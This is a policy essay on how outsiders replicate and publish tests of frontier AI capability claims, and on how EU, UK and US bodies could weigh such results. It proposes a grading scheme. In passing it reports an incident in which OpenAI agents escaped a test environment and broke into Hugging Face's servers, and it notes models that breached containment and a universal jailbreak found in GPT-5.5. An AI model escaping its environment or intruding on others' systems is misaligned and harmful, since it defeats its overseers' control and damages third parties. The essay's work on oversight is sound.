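Publishing logs and harnesses is the cheapest remedy, and several evaluators already do it. Kapoor and colleagues released their harness and the logs of all their runs, about 2.5 billion tokens. When they searched the logs, they found a serious fault in an agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer-service test. The agent's examples included real questions from the benchmark. They had already paid for the runs, but they dropped the results. Anyone can now search the same logs for other mistakes without paying for new runs.

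### Outsiders inside the company

Some evaluators now work inside the laboratories. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes giving outsiders much the same access as employees to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and reports that METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September to hosting embedded evaluators, who would see models before release. This solves the access problem for a few organisations, but the company still chooses them and sets the terms.

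The terms of outside access can be narrow. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. Goyal and colleagues report that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

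An inquiry like this depends on employees who are willing to talk. In the autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the firings on 2 October, a week before OpenAI gave its public account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, but gave no details.

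The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the reason was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping advanced AI systems monitorable. According to the three researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

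Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate, and a member of OpenAI's staff says that contact with METR led to dismissal. A company can legitimately keep some secrets even from an evaluator it invited, but unless OpenAI explains where the line was, other employees have a reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. The three researchers wrote that they feared the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety, and urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside monitors.

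## Reasons to publish positive and negative results

Someone with the access and money to test a capability claim still has to decide whether to publish the result. That decision depends partly on what they stand to gain from confirming the claim or showing that it is less impressive than it sounded.

| Author | Gain from confirming a claim | Gain from deflating it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a rival product | Customers believe that AI can do the job | Customers stop waiting for the rival's model |
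| Academic | A basis for further papers and good relations with the laboratory | Citations for correcting a famous result |
| Job-seeker or hobbyist | Evidence of skill to show an employer | Attention, at the risk of a public mistake |
| Safety researcher worried about fast progress | Support for the warning | Credibility outside the field |
| Sceptic with an audience | A reputation for fairness | Support for a position already taken in public |
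| AI laboratory | Support for its own claims | A weaker-looking rival or critic |

### Interests and biased results

AISLE sells a system for finding software flaws that works with many models, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. In *"Mythos" at Home*, Fort tells readers that they don't need Mythos to secure their code. The post also warns that a US directive can cut foreign customers off from an American model, whereas AISLE's system can run on a customer's own machines.

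The evidence that this interest biased AISLE's results is mixed. The company left repaired code out of its first test, although it warned in the same post that a tool that flags everything is "useless at scale". But Fort included a test first run in May 2025, eleven months before the Mythos announcement, and acknowledged that two newer Anthropic models now pass it. The second post highlights a University of California, Berkeley ranking that puts AISLE first in three of eight categories. The ranking counts only public findings, and most of Anthropic's were still confidential in April.

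By contrast, AISLE published its full transcripts, then ran and reported the repaired-code test that weakened its own headline claim. Fort also predicted that AISLE would be credited with more than one flaw in a batch of curl flaws awaiting publication. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) later reported that AISLE had found six of 18 newly disclosed curl flaws. Curl's maintainers decide which reports are real flaws, so AISLE's commercial interest can't explain that result.

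A company's commercial interest doesn't reliably predict what it will report. Semgrep also sells code-scanning tools, but its headline result was that even leading models did badly on whole files, while AISLE's was that cheap models did well on a single function. Either result can help sell software used alongside a model.

Hobbyists can gain a research career from publishing, as Peters did when the first hacking study led to grants and a new research group. A METR employee funded the later work, which gave Peters a reason to use METR's methods, but nothing in the public record suggests that the funding depended on finding fast growth.

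Safety researchers sometimes publish results that weaken their own case. METR lowered its recent time horizon estimates when it corrected its code, and it reported that project maintainers would reject many of the agents' passing solutions. These results make it less likely that METR suppresses inconvenient findings, though they can't rule out bias in its other choices.

Sceptics gain when events appear to prove them right. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, told readers in April not to panic about Mythos. Two months later, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he claimed vindication because the world had not ended and Anthropic had released a version with added safeguards. The lack of a disaster is evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but it doesn't show whether the model could build exploits. The release doesn't show this either, because the safeguards were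 there to limit what users could do.

Laboratories have commercial reasons to make dramatic claims. The security researcher Bruce Schneier suggested that hinting at Mythos's abilities without proving them would raise Anthropic's valuation. The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing power to serve customers. If so, Anthropic had a business reason for restricting the model, though it could also have had a safety reason. AISI's tests are much better evidence of what Mythos could do than Anthropic's motives are.

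Laboratories can also choose which private records to release when they answer critics. OpenAI's explanation for o3's lower FrontierMath score was plausible, but no outsider could rerun the December version to check it.

### How AISLE's result spread

Fort wrote in the opening summary that AISLE had taken "the specific vulnerabilities Anthropic showcases" and that small models had recovered much of the analysis. AISLE had tested only two of those vulnerabilities, and only the easier one produced the eight-out-of-eight result. Later in the post, Fort said the experiments did not show that open models could find and exploit the flaw without help. The correction of 9 April, with the results on repaired code, appears in the middle of the post, while the opening still gives the eight-out-of-eight result without mentioning the false alarms.

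Some early readers of AISLE's article kept its main qualification. Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that open-weight models could do a fair amount of what Mythos could "in a simplified preparation". A forum post linking to the article left that qualification out of its title, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*. The post drew 391 points and 116 comments in about two hours. One comment quoted Anthropic's description of its thousand-run search and objected that AISLE had shown its models where to look.

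The following week, Newport, a computer scientist and author, counted AISLE's experiment twice in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*. He first credited it to the head of Hugging Face, who had only been quoting AISLE, and then listed Fort's test as a further "similar" finding. A reader pointed this out in the comments, but the article still lists two findings. Newport concluded that readers should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone independently verifies them. AISLE is also an AI company, so its claim needed the same verification.

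The Decoder wrote in a headline that the myth of Mythos "crumbles", and described AISLE's and Vidoc's tests as independent replications. AISLE was independent of Anthropic but had a commercial stake in the result. The Decoder did report the failures on repaired code, but far below the headline.

Compare the Cloud's *The AI cybersecurity cost equation that the Anthropic Mythos debate is missing* later reported that AISLE had tested Mythos against the cheaper models and got "identical results" at less than a thousandth of the price, but AISLE never had access to Mythos. The price comparison also used Mythos's output price of $125 per million tokens, while its input price of $25 is only about 230 times the cheap model's $0.11. Mythos had also searched hundreds of files, while AISLE's models each read one function.

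Some prominent commentators either missed the correction or left it out. Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, a Guardian essay he reposted on 14 May, that AISLE had "reproduced Anthropic's published results" with smaller models. He did not mention the selected code or the false alarms. He took the danger seriously, arguing that many models, including Mythos, were becoming good at attacks. But he also said in an interview with The Tech Report, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, that many smaller models were just as capable, which AISLE's test did not establish.

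Bouček (2026) reports in *Bruce Schneier* that AISLE co-hosted an event with Schneier in Prague at the end of June. Readers may want to know about that connection, but the event came after the essay and doesn't show that AISLE influenced the essay.

Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity* described AISLE's two flaws as "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes". *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also wrote that an "independent analysis" had found many of the same flaws. The post made a stronger criticism using Anthropic's own data. Mythos fully succeeded in 72% of attempts at one exploit-building test, but nearly always with the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

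A short account can include the correction. In *The Jagged Frontier of AI Security*, the investor Tunguz reported in a few lines that only one model had recognised the repaired code as safe in all three runs. He also concluded that cheap models used widely outperform expensive ones used sparingly. That went further than the evidence, because AISLE had not compared the two approaches.

By 30 June, Axios was reporting that a range of security tools rivalled Mythos at both finding and exploiting flaws. The curl discoveries it cited for AISLE support only the claim about finding flaws, and Fort claims no more than that.

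The retellings of AISLE's first test all report the same experiment. Their correlation *ρ* in the earlier formula for correlated estimates is therefore 1, so they count as one piece of evidence no matter how many there are.

### Lucky successes and unpublished failures

Suppose 20 people independently ask a cheap model to solve a problem that is too hard for it, and each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. If people post only their successes, readers will probably see at least one success and none of the failures.

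Publishing only successes greatly weakens the evidence they provide. Suppose the model would succeed half the time if it had the ability and 5% of the time if it didn't. A success from one person who had promised to publish either result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.05, or 10. If 20 people each test the model once and post only successes, at least one post is almost certain if the ability is real and 64% likely if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio for seeing at least one post is only about 1.6.

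The number of posts would help, because a real ability with a 50% success rate would produce about ten successes in 20 attempts. If readers knew that all 20 people had tried and only one had succeeded, that result would be about 20,000 times more likely under a 5% rate than under a 50% rate. These figures assume independent attempts. People who copy each other's prompts will tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a lone lucky success less likely.

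Unpublished failures can make a laboratory's claims look stronger or weaker. When people hide failed reruns, the laboratory's scores look better supported than they are. Hiding failed substitution tests makes cheap models look more capable and the frontier model less special.

Outsiders have an understandable reason to hide failed replications, because they often can't tell a false claim from a poor harness. Suppose a claim has an 80% chance of being true, and a home-made harness would reproduce a true claim only 40% of the time. Even if a false claim would always fail, a failure lowers the odds that the claim is true only from 4:1 to 2.4:1, or a 71% chance. The outsider has spent the money and learned little, and publishing the failure risks a public correction from someone with a better harness.

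Such failures would be much more useful if they were published together. If ten people failed with ten independently built harnesses, the same calculation would lower the claim's probability to about 2%. If all ten used the same faulty software, the other nine failures would add little evidence to the first.

Measuring this publication bias requires a list of attempts that includes the unpublished ones, and AI capability claims have no such public register. Social scientists had one for a shared survey programme, and *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) followed 221 of its experiments. Researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and journals were 40 points more likely to publish them.

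Some machine learning studies have counted failed replications. *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) reports attempts to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without using the original code. About 64% succeeded. Because Raff reported the failures too, the study gives a success rate, but it doesn't measure publication bias because it can't show how many failures other people left unpublished. It also covered older methods, not frontier models.

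### Recording attempts in advance

Testers, including hobbyists, can limit selective reporting at almost no cost by publishing a dated plan before they start. The plan should name the model version, prompts, harness, budget and number of runs, and define success. For AISLE's first test, the plan could have specified runs on both flawed and repaired code, and a marking scheme for partial explanations.

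Psychology provides some evidence that advance plans matter. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared ordinary papers with papers that journals had accepted before the results were known. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the papers accepted in advance. Part of the difference may be because researchers chose riskier hypotheses for the papers accepted in advance.

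A plan can't force anyone to publish, but a public register would at least show which studies hadn't published their results. The register also needs a full count of attempts, including trial runs, crashed runs and runs on models that the author later dropped, because a single run can mislead. On AISLE's test program that looks unsafe but is safe, o4-mini was right in one of three runs and Qwen3 32B in three of four, so a single run could have made either model look capable or incapable.

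Full transcripts let readers check for problems that a count can't reveal, such as cheating, generous marking or hints. In its prompt for the OpenBSD flaw, AISLE told the models to consider what happens when a sequence number wraps around, which is close to the cause of the flaw. Anyone could see this because AISLE published its transcripts. Transcripts of working exploits could help attackers, so testers may need to show those only to the software's maintainers until a fix is available.

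### Where replicators can publish

Experts comment fastest on forums. Moss's analysis of METR's data drew replies from METR staff and a correction in the same thread, and Brower's challenge led AISLE to publish new results within days. But striking headlines also get more attention there, and readers who don't open the comments will miss any correction made in them.

arXiv, the main preprint server for machine learning, gives replications a permanent, citable form. On 1 October 2026, it limited each submitter to two new papers a month and three active submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

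The limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different members submit, which a lone researcher can't do. Avasthi (2026) adds that rejected papers count towards the limit, and objects that moderators' available time now determines how much science people can share. Few hobbyists could currently finish more than two good replications a month, but the objection will become more serious if AI agents make careful replications fast and cheap.

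Other arXiv rules may be a bigger obstacle for newcomers. Gault (2026) reports that new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author since January. Before that, an academic email address was enough. Moderators are also trying to reduce "thin papers of narrow scope", and a paper that only reruns one benchmark score could look like one of these. Combining several replication attempts in a single paper, including the failures, would use fewer submissions and give readers a better record.

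The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018, invites people to test the claims of published papers. It gives students a recognised reason to write up failed replications as well as successful ones. However, it focuses on research papers, while many frontier capability claims appear only in launch posts and system cards.

*Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) proposes a prominent place for work that challenges earlier research. This would give academics a stronger career reason to publish corrections, but a track that accepted only refutations would give them little reason to report successful reruns. Accepting replication plans before the results are known would reward both kinds of result. Conference review takes months, and a company may change or withdraw the model in that time, so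 replicators would still need to post their results and logs elsewhere first.

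## How governance bodies could weigh outside results

A replication can affect policy only if a public body can receive it, judge it and act on it. By late 2026, the European Union had strong legal powers to do this, while the British and American AI institutes still relied mostly on companies' cooperation.

### European alerts and evaluations

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI models pose "systemic risk". According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model is capable enough to qualify if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

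A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain formally to the AI Office. This might cover a start-up like AISLE for the models its product uses, but not a researcher who only runs tests. The researcher's best route is the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts whose appointment the European Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

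The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning about a model. The European Commission's *Article 90*, which gives the text of the law, allows an alert if the panel suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the legal test for systemic risk. An alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative, which is broad enough to cover a hobbyist's published logs.

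*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. Panel members can start preparing an alert without being asked, but sending one takes a majority, which is 31 votes on a full panel. If three members want a hearing to gather evidence, the Chair can ask for one, and a replicator could explain the work there. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to act on it or close it. That is too short to settle a disputed replication, so the panel would have to do most of the checking before it votes.

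The AI Office can also test a model itself. It may do so under the European Commission's *Article 92* when a company's answers don't settle whether the company is obeying the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert. In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set detailed rules. They allow the Commission to demand the model's weights and the same access as the company's employees, and to make the company switch off logging that would record the tests. A rerun on these terms would avoid most of the obstacles outsiders face, such as refusals, missing harnesses and uncertainty about the model version.

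The Commission can appoint outside experts to run these tests. It must consider their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months, and whether they have secure systems or access to someone else's. A lone researcher could therefore qualify by working in another organisation's secure facility. The company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides whether to end the appointment.

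In urgent cases, the July rules let the Commission keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding that its provider has broken the law. High capability isn't an infringement by itself, so an outside replication could contribute to such a finding only if it relates to one of the provider's legal duties. For example, it could show that the provider's risk assessment had missed a dangerous ability.

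The AI Office began by sending its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel later contributed questions to requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had breached containment. These requests concerned incidents, not benchmark scores, but the AI Office could use the same power to make a company disclose its harness, token budget or number of failed attempts.

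In an open letter from November, signatories including the computer scientist Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They say that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations.

### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

Companies can sign a voluntary code to help show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), says that adequately qualified outside evaluators should test a model with systemic risk before release. A company can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already judged safe. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

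After release, signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- that version's written reasoning, where it exists
- the version with the fewest safeguards

The last of these matters most for tests of hacking and biology, where refusals are most likely. The company may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and may not retaliate against evaluators for publishing if they follow the rules. It can delay publication by at most 30 business days unless, for example, disclosure would materially increase the risk.

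These protections cover evaluators who receive access under the company's published selection criteria. They don't clearly protect a hobbyist using an ordinary account, who may still need the kind of safe harbour that researchers have sought since 2024. Thirty business days is about six weeks, whereas AISLE published its first test of the Mythos claims within days.

The code also requires signatories to document their own evaluations for the AI Office. They must explain how they elicited the model's abilities and compare its scores with human baselines where relevant. They must supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. Five samples can be enough to reveal a strange prompt or a broken grader, but they are too few to confirm a success rate. If 10% of a model's successes came from cheating, five random successes would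 include no cheating 59% of the time.

Outside evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they study, skill in testing models, and secure systems. Peters, who had no professional hacking experience, would probably not qualify to evaluate cybersecurity risks, but Lyptus, which hired ten professionals, might. An unqualified researcher's work can still count, because the code tells companies to monitor their models after release and lists public leaderboards and work with independent researchers among the ways to do it. Companies may have to update their risk report based on what they learn.

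The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop where experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal that covers evaluators' qualifications and their financial and managerial independence. The invitation, the Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), presents the requirements as applying to organisations, which makes them a poor fit for people who work alone.

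### Britain and the United States

AISI has deep technical expertise and early access to many models, but no legal power to block a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and it released the model even though AISI could not properly test the final version.

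AISI can also pay outsiders to investigate a question. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. 157 people attempted hacking challenges, and half of these people had access to AI. That access generally made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed a whole attack. The models refused requests from half of the people with access, so the trial measured the models with their safeguards on, not their full ability.

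AISI also publishes advice that outsiders can follow without any formal status. Its guidance for third-party evaluators covers the choice of benchmarks, comparable settings and scoring, and AISI says it includes specific recommendations on elicitation. In separate advice on reporting, AISI asks evaluators to describe each evaluation and its elicitation, and calls uncertainty estimates "critical for statistical validity". A hobbyist who follows this advice produces results that are easier for any government to use.

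In the United States, CAISI tests models through voluntary agreements with companies. Like AISI, it can't make a company act on what it finds.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about such risks, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A replication that contradicted a published risk assessment could therefore interest the state's attorney general, who enforces the law.

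SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. But the law defines these incidents narrowly, as events such as injuries caused by a loss of control over a model. A replication showing that a model is better at hacking than its developer claimed would not usually qualify.

An Illinois bill would go further, with audits of whether companies follow their own safety policies. These audits could confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but wouldn't necessarily show that the tests were good. Transformer reports that AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, endorsed the bill in April 2026. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte was preparing a bill that would override state AI laws. Representative Sam Liccardo declined to co-sponsor it, saying it lacked requirements needed to ensure "a race to the top, to safety".

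American lawmakers also face a dispute over whether evaluators should need a licence. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which would not require one. The Next Web reported that safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Licensing would let the government remove careless or captured evaluators, which matters if companies choose and pay them, but it would also favour established firms. A sensible compromise would require a licence only for evaluations that a company uses to meet a legal duty, and leave anyone free to publish a replication or send it to an agency.

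Official bodies use outside evidence, but seldom from lone researchers. AISI compared its cyber trend with METR's but did not mention Peters or Lyptus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises published research, so officials can learn of small studies through it, but a citation there does not commit any government to anything. There is no well-known case of a regulator imposing a duty on an AI company because of a lone researcher's replication.

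### How chemicals regulators weigh academic studies

Chemicals regulators have faced a similar problem for decades, because companies pay for many of the safety studies of their own products while academics publish competing results. Industry studies usually follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a set of rules on record-keeping, equipment, written procedures and inspections. The United States introduced GLP in the 1970s after investigators found fraudulent and careless work at commercial testing laboratories. GLP's great advantage is that inspectors can reconstruct a study from its records.

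In 1997, Klimisch, Andreae and Tillmann, three scientists at the chemical company BASF, proposed a system for scoring the reliability of studies that regulators widely adopted. It puts each study into one of four categories: reliable without restriction, reliable with restrictions, not reliable, or not assignable because the report lacks detail. A study that follows Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) and an official test guideline can easily earn the top score, but an academic study with a new method usually can't, even if the method is better at detecting harm.

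*Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (Myers et al., 2009) criticized American and European agencies for relying mainly on two industry-funded GLP studies of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics, and giving little weight to hundreds of publicly funded studies. The paper argued that following GLP doesn't make a study valid, because GLP requires neither sensitive methods nor independent replication. Defenders of the agencies replied that standard studies use validated methods and more animals, and that regulators can inspect their raw data. Both sides had a point, since good records make errors easier to find but don't make a test more sensitive.

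Later schemes judged relevance separately from reliability. CRED, a method for studies of chemicals' effects on wildlife, has 20 criteria for reliability and 13 for relevance. Kase and colleagues (2016) asked 75 risk assessors from 12 countries to try both CRED and the older scoring system, and found that CRED gave more consistent results.

In 2023, the European Food Safety Authority cut its safe daily intake of BPA by a factor of 20,000, based on an effect on immune cells in mice that an academic group had reported. The authority had published clear criteria for judging studies in advance. This made it easier to see where Germany's risk assessment institute disagreed, but the institute still proposed a limit 1,000 times higher.

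The AI Office's plan to score evaluators could repeat the mistake Myers and colleagues described if people took an evaluator's good score to mean that its test was good. METR is highly qualified, but an error in its code inflated its recent time-horizon estimates for almost a year. Mavrin, working alone, matched OpenAI's published scores where the standard leaderboard had not. The Commission has already tried judging the evaluations themselves. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI providers see EU network of model evaluators peer-review external evaluations* that evaluators reviewed third-party assessments at a workshop held to help write the EU's rules.

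### How heavily should outsiders count?

Supporters of outside testing usually start with independence. Rumman Chowdhury, who leads the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that evaluations can be biased when "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Shakeel Hashim made the same complaint in Transformer about OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5. But an evaluator that is independent of one company may still have ties to another. The Commission's rule on experts handles this well because it requires contracts with every provider to be considered, not just those with the one under investigation.

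Outsiders are also fast, but RAND's trial took longer. It ran from September 2025 to January 2026, and the results came out on 28 May. By then GPT-5, the newest model it tested, was more than nine months old, and AISI had already tested far stronger ones. The delay doesn't make the trial a worse study, because it answered a harder question than AISLE did, using real people and a control group. But an agency that waits for studies of this quality will always be assessing older models.

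Openness also helps because it lets many people check a result, but they may not look in the right place. Brower pointed out the missing control in AISLE's first test, while many critics overlooked METR's coding error.

The strongest reason to give outsiders' results little weight is poor elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluations set no upper limit on what a model can do, and this applies especially to evaluations by people with small budgets and home-made harnesses. The Code of Practice asks evaluators to match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, which few hobbyists can do. But this objection applies mainly to failures to reproduce a capability. If a hobbyist gets a model to do something dangerous that its developer said it couldn't do, a poor harness makes the result more worrying.

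Outside evidence can also be manipulated. A company could pay sympathetic researchers for replications or publicise only the favourable ones, and a rival could send an agency dozens of weak complaints. AI agents will make this easier. Agencies can limit the damage by requiring people who submit evidence to declare their interests, and by counting repeated reports of the same result or near-identical tests as one piece of evidence.

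Another concern is that some outside testers face little accountability. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that providers can face fines for giving the AI Office incomplete or misleading information, whereas a hobbyist who publishes a careless result risks only embarrassment. Open materials can partly replace penalties, because an agency that can repeat the analysis has less need to trust the person who did it. Agencies can therefore take an anonymous claim seriously if it comes with complete logs, but should give it little weight if it has none.

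These arguments support giving a result different weights in different decisions. An action is worth taking if *pB* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the result is right, *B* is the benefit of acting if it is right, and *C* is the cost of acting. If the benefit is €1 million, a rerun that costs €100,000 is worthwhile when the result has more than a 10% chance of being right, while a duty that costs a company €600,000 needs more than a 60% chance. A letter asking the company questions might cost €5,000. Its benefit might be only €100,000, because it merely leads to further steps, but it would still be worth sending if the result had more than a 5% chance of being right. An agency can therefore ask questions on quite weak evidence.

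### A proposed grading scheme

The scheme below is a proposal, and no regulator uses it. It has six questions about a replication, each answered "yes", "partly" or "no".

| Question | Yes | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Did it test the same claim and model version? | Same task, version and conditions | Part of the claim, or the same method on new tasks |
| Are the materials open? | The agency can repeat the analysis from the prompts, data and logs | Only some are available |
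| Did it measure errors in both directions? | Measured false successes and false failures | Measured or prevented one kind |
| Did it count attempts? | Reports every run, with enough runs to estimate a rate | Reports too few runs, or only the final ones |
| Did the authors declare their interests? | Funding, products and ties are clear | Some are clear |
| Have the original authors answered? | They replied in public, or stayed silent for 30 days after a direct request | They engaged with the work but not with its main findings |

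A substitution test uses a different model by design, so the first question for these tests is whether the task matches the original claim. Researchers can show dangerous materials, such as working exploits, only to the agency and still get a "yes" for openness. If a company doesn't reply within 30 days, that counts as an answer, because it could otherwise block the highest grade by ignoring its critics.

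The answers lead to one of four grades, each of which permits a more expensive action.

| Grade | Minimum answers | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, as long as the author names the model, the claim and the result | Record it |
| 2 | "Partly" on the claim and the materials | Question the laboratory |
| 3 | "Partly" on the first five questions | Commission a rerun with full access |
| 4 | "Yes" on all six, and a full-access rerun or an output check has confirmed the result | Impose a duty |

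There is no total score, because a study with perfect paperwork could then earn a high grade despite testing the wrong thing, which was the complaint about GLP. Few outsiders could reach grade 4 on their own, but a rerun with full access can supply the answers that the original replication lacked.

In the EU, grade 2 corresponds to a request for information and grade 3 to a Commission evaluation. At grade 4, the company might have a duty to correct a risk report, add safeguards or restrict access to the model. AISI and CAISI could use the first three grades, but they would need the company's consent for the rerun and a regulator or legislature to impose any such duty.

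Agencies should demand more evidence before relaxing a safeguard than before asking about a danger. A failed replication should not remove a duty unless a well-funded test with full access also fails to find the capability. Agencies should also date their grades. If the leading models' time horizons keep doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated for cybersecurity, they will be about 2.4 times as long after six months.

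### Grading Peters and AISLE

Peters's hacking study and AISLE's first test of the Mythos claims are useful examples because later work showed where each was right and wrong. The table has two grades for AISLE's test, one without the runs on repaired code that the company added later and one with them.

| Question | Peters (July 2025) | AISLE, as first published | AISLE, with repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
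| Same claim? | Partly: METR's method on new tasks | Partly: recognising a flaw, not finding or exploiting it | Partly: the same |
| Open materials? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Errors in both directions? | Partly: blocked web searches for solutions, but did not measure contamination or the effect of low tool limits | No: no sound code to match the flawed function | Yes: 18 of 18 correct on flawed code, 6 of 18 on repaired code |
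| Attempts counted? | Yes: one per task, over hundreds of tasks | Partly: one run per model | Partly: three runs per model on each version |
| Interests declared? | Yes: unfunded and written mainly to learn | Yes: AISLE wrote as a seller of security tools | Yes |
| Original authors answered? | Partly: a METR employee funded the follow-up | No known reply from Anthropic | No known reply from Anthropic |
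| **Grade** | **3: commission a rerun** | **2: question the laboratory** | **3: commission a rerun** |

Giving Peters grade 3 would have led to roughly what happened, which was a larger follow-up study by Lyptus. An agency could have checked the result faster by running the same models on private tasks with larger budgets. The scheme wouldn't have allowed a duty based on Peters's figure of six minutes. The grade depends on a judgement call, since an assessor who thought blocking web searches was too little to count as "partly" would give Peters grade 2.

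AISLE's original result would have justified a letter to Anthropic. The most useful questions would have been how many of Anthropic's runs had covered the flawed file and how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms on sound code. The repaired-code runs weakened AISLE's headline claim but raised the result's grade, because they made the test informative. The grade measures how much an agency can do with a result, regardless of which side it favours.

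At grade 3, an agency with access to Mythos Preview, such as AISI, could have run the missing comparison on both versions of the function. If each run used 5,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, 100 runs on each version would have cost about $275 at the model's listed prices and measured each error rate to within about 10 percentage points. These runs would have tested only whether the model could recognise the flaw. To test whether Mythos Preview was better at finding it among hundreds of files, the agency would have had to run a longer search with every model.

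These two cases can't show that the scheme works, because the outcomes were already known when the rules were written. A fair test would resemble the one that Kase and colleagues ran for chemicals. Several assessors would separately grade a set of older replications without knowing what later studies found. The questions would need clearer definitions if the assessors often disagreed, and would need to be replaced if high grades did not go to the results that later held up.
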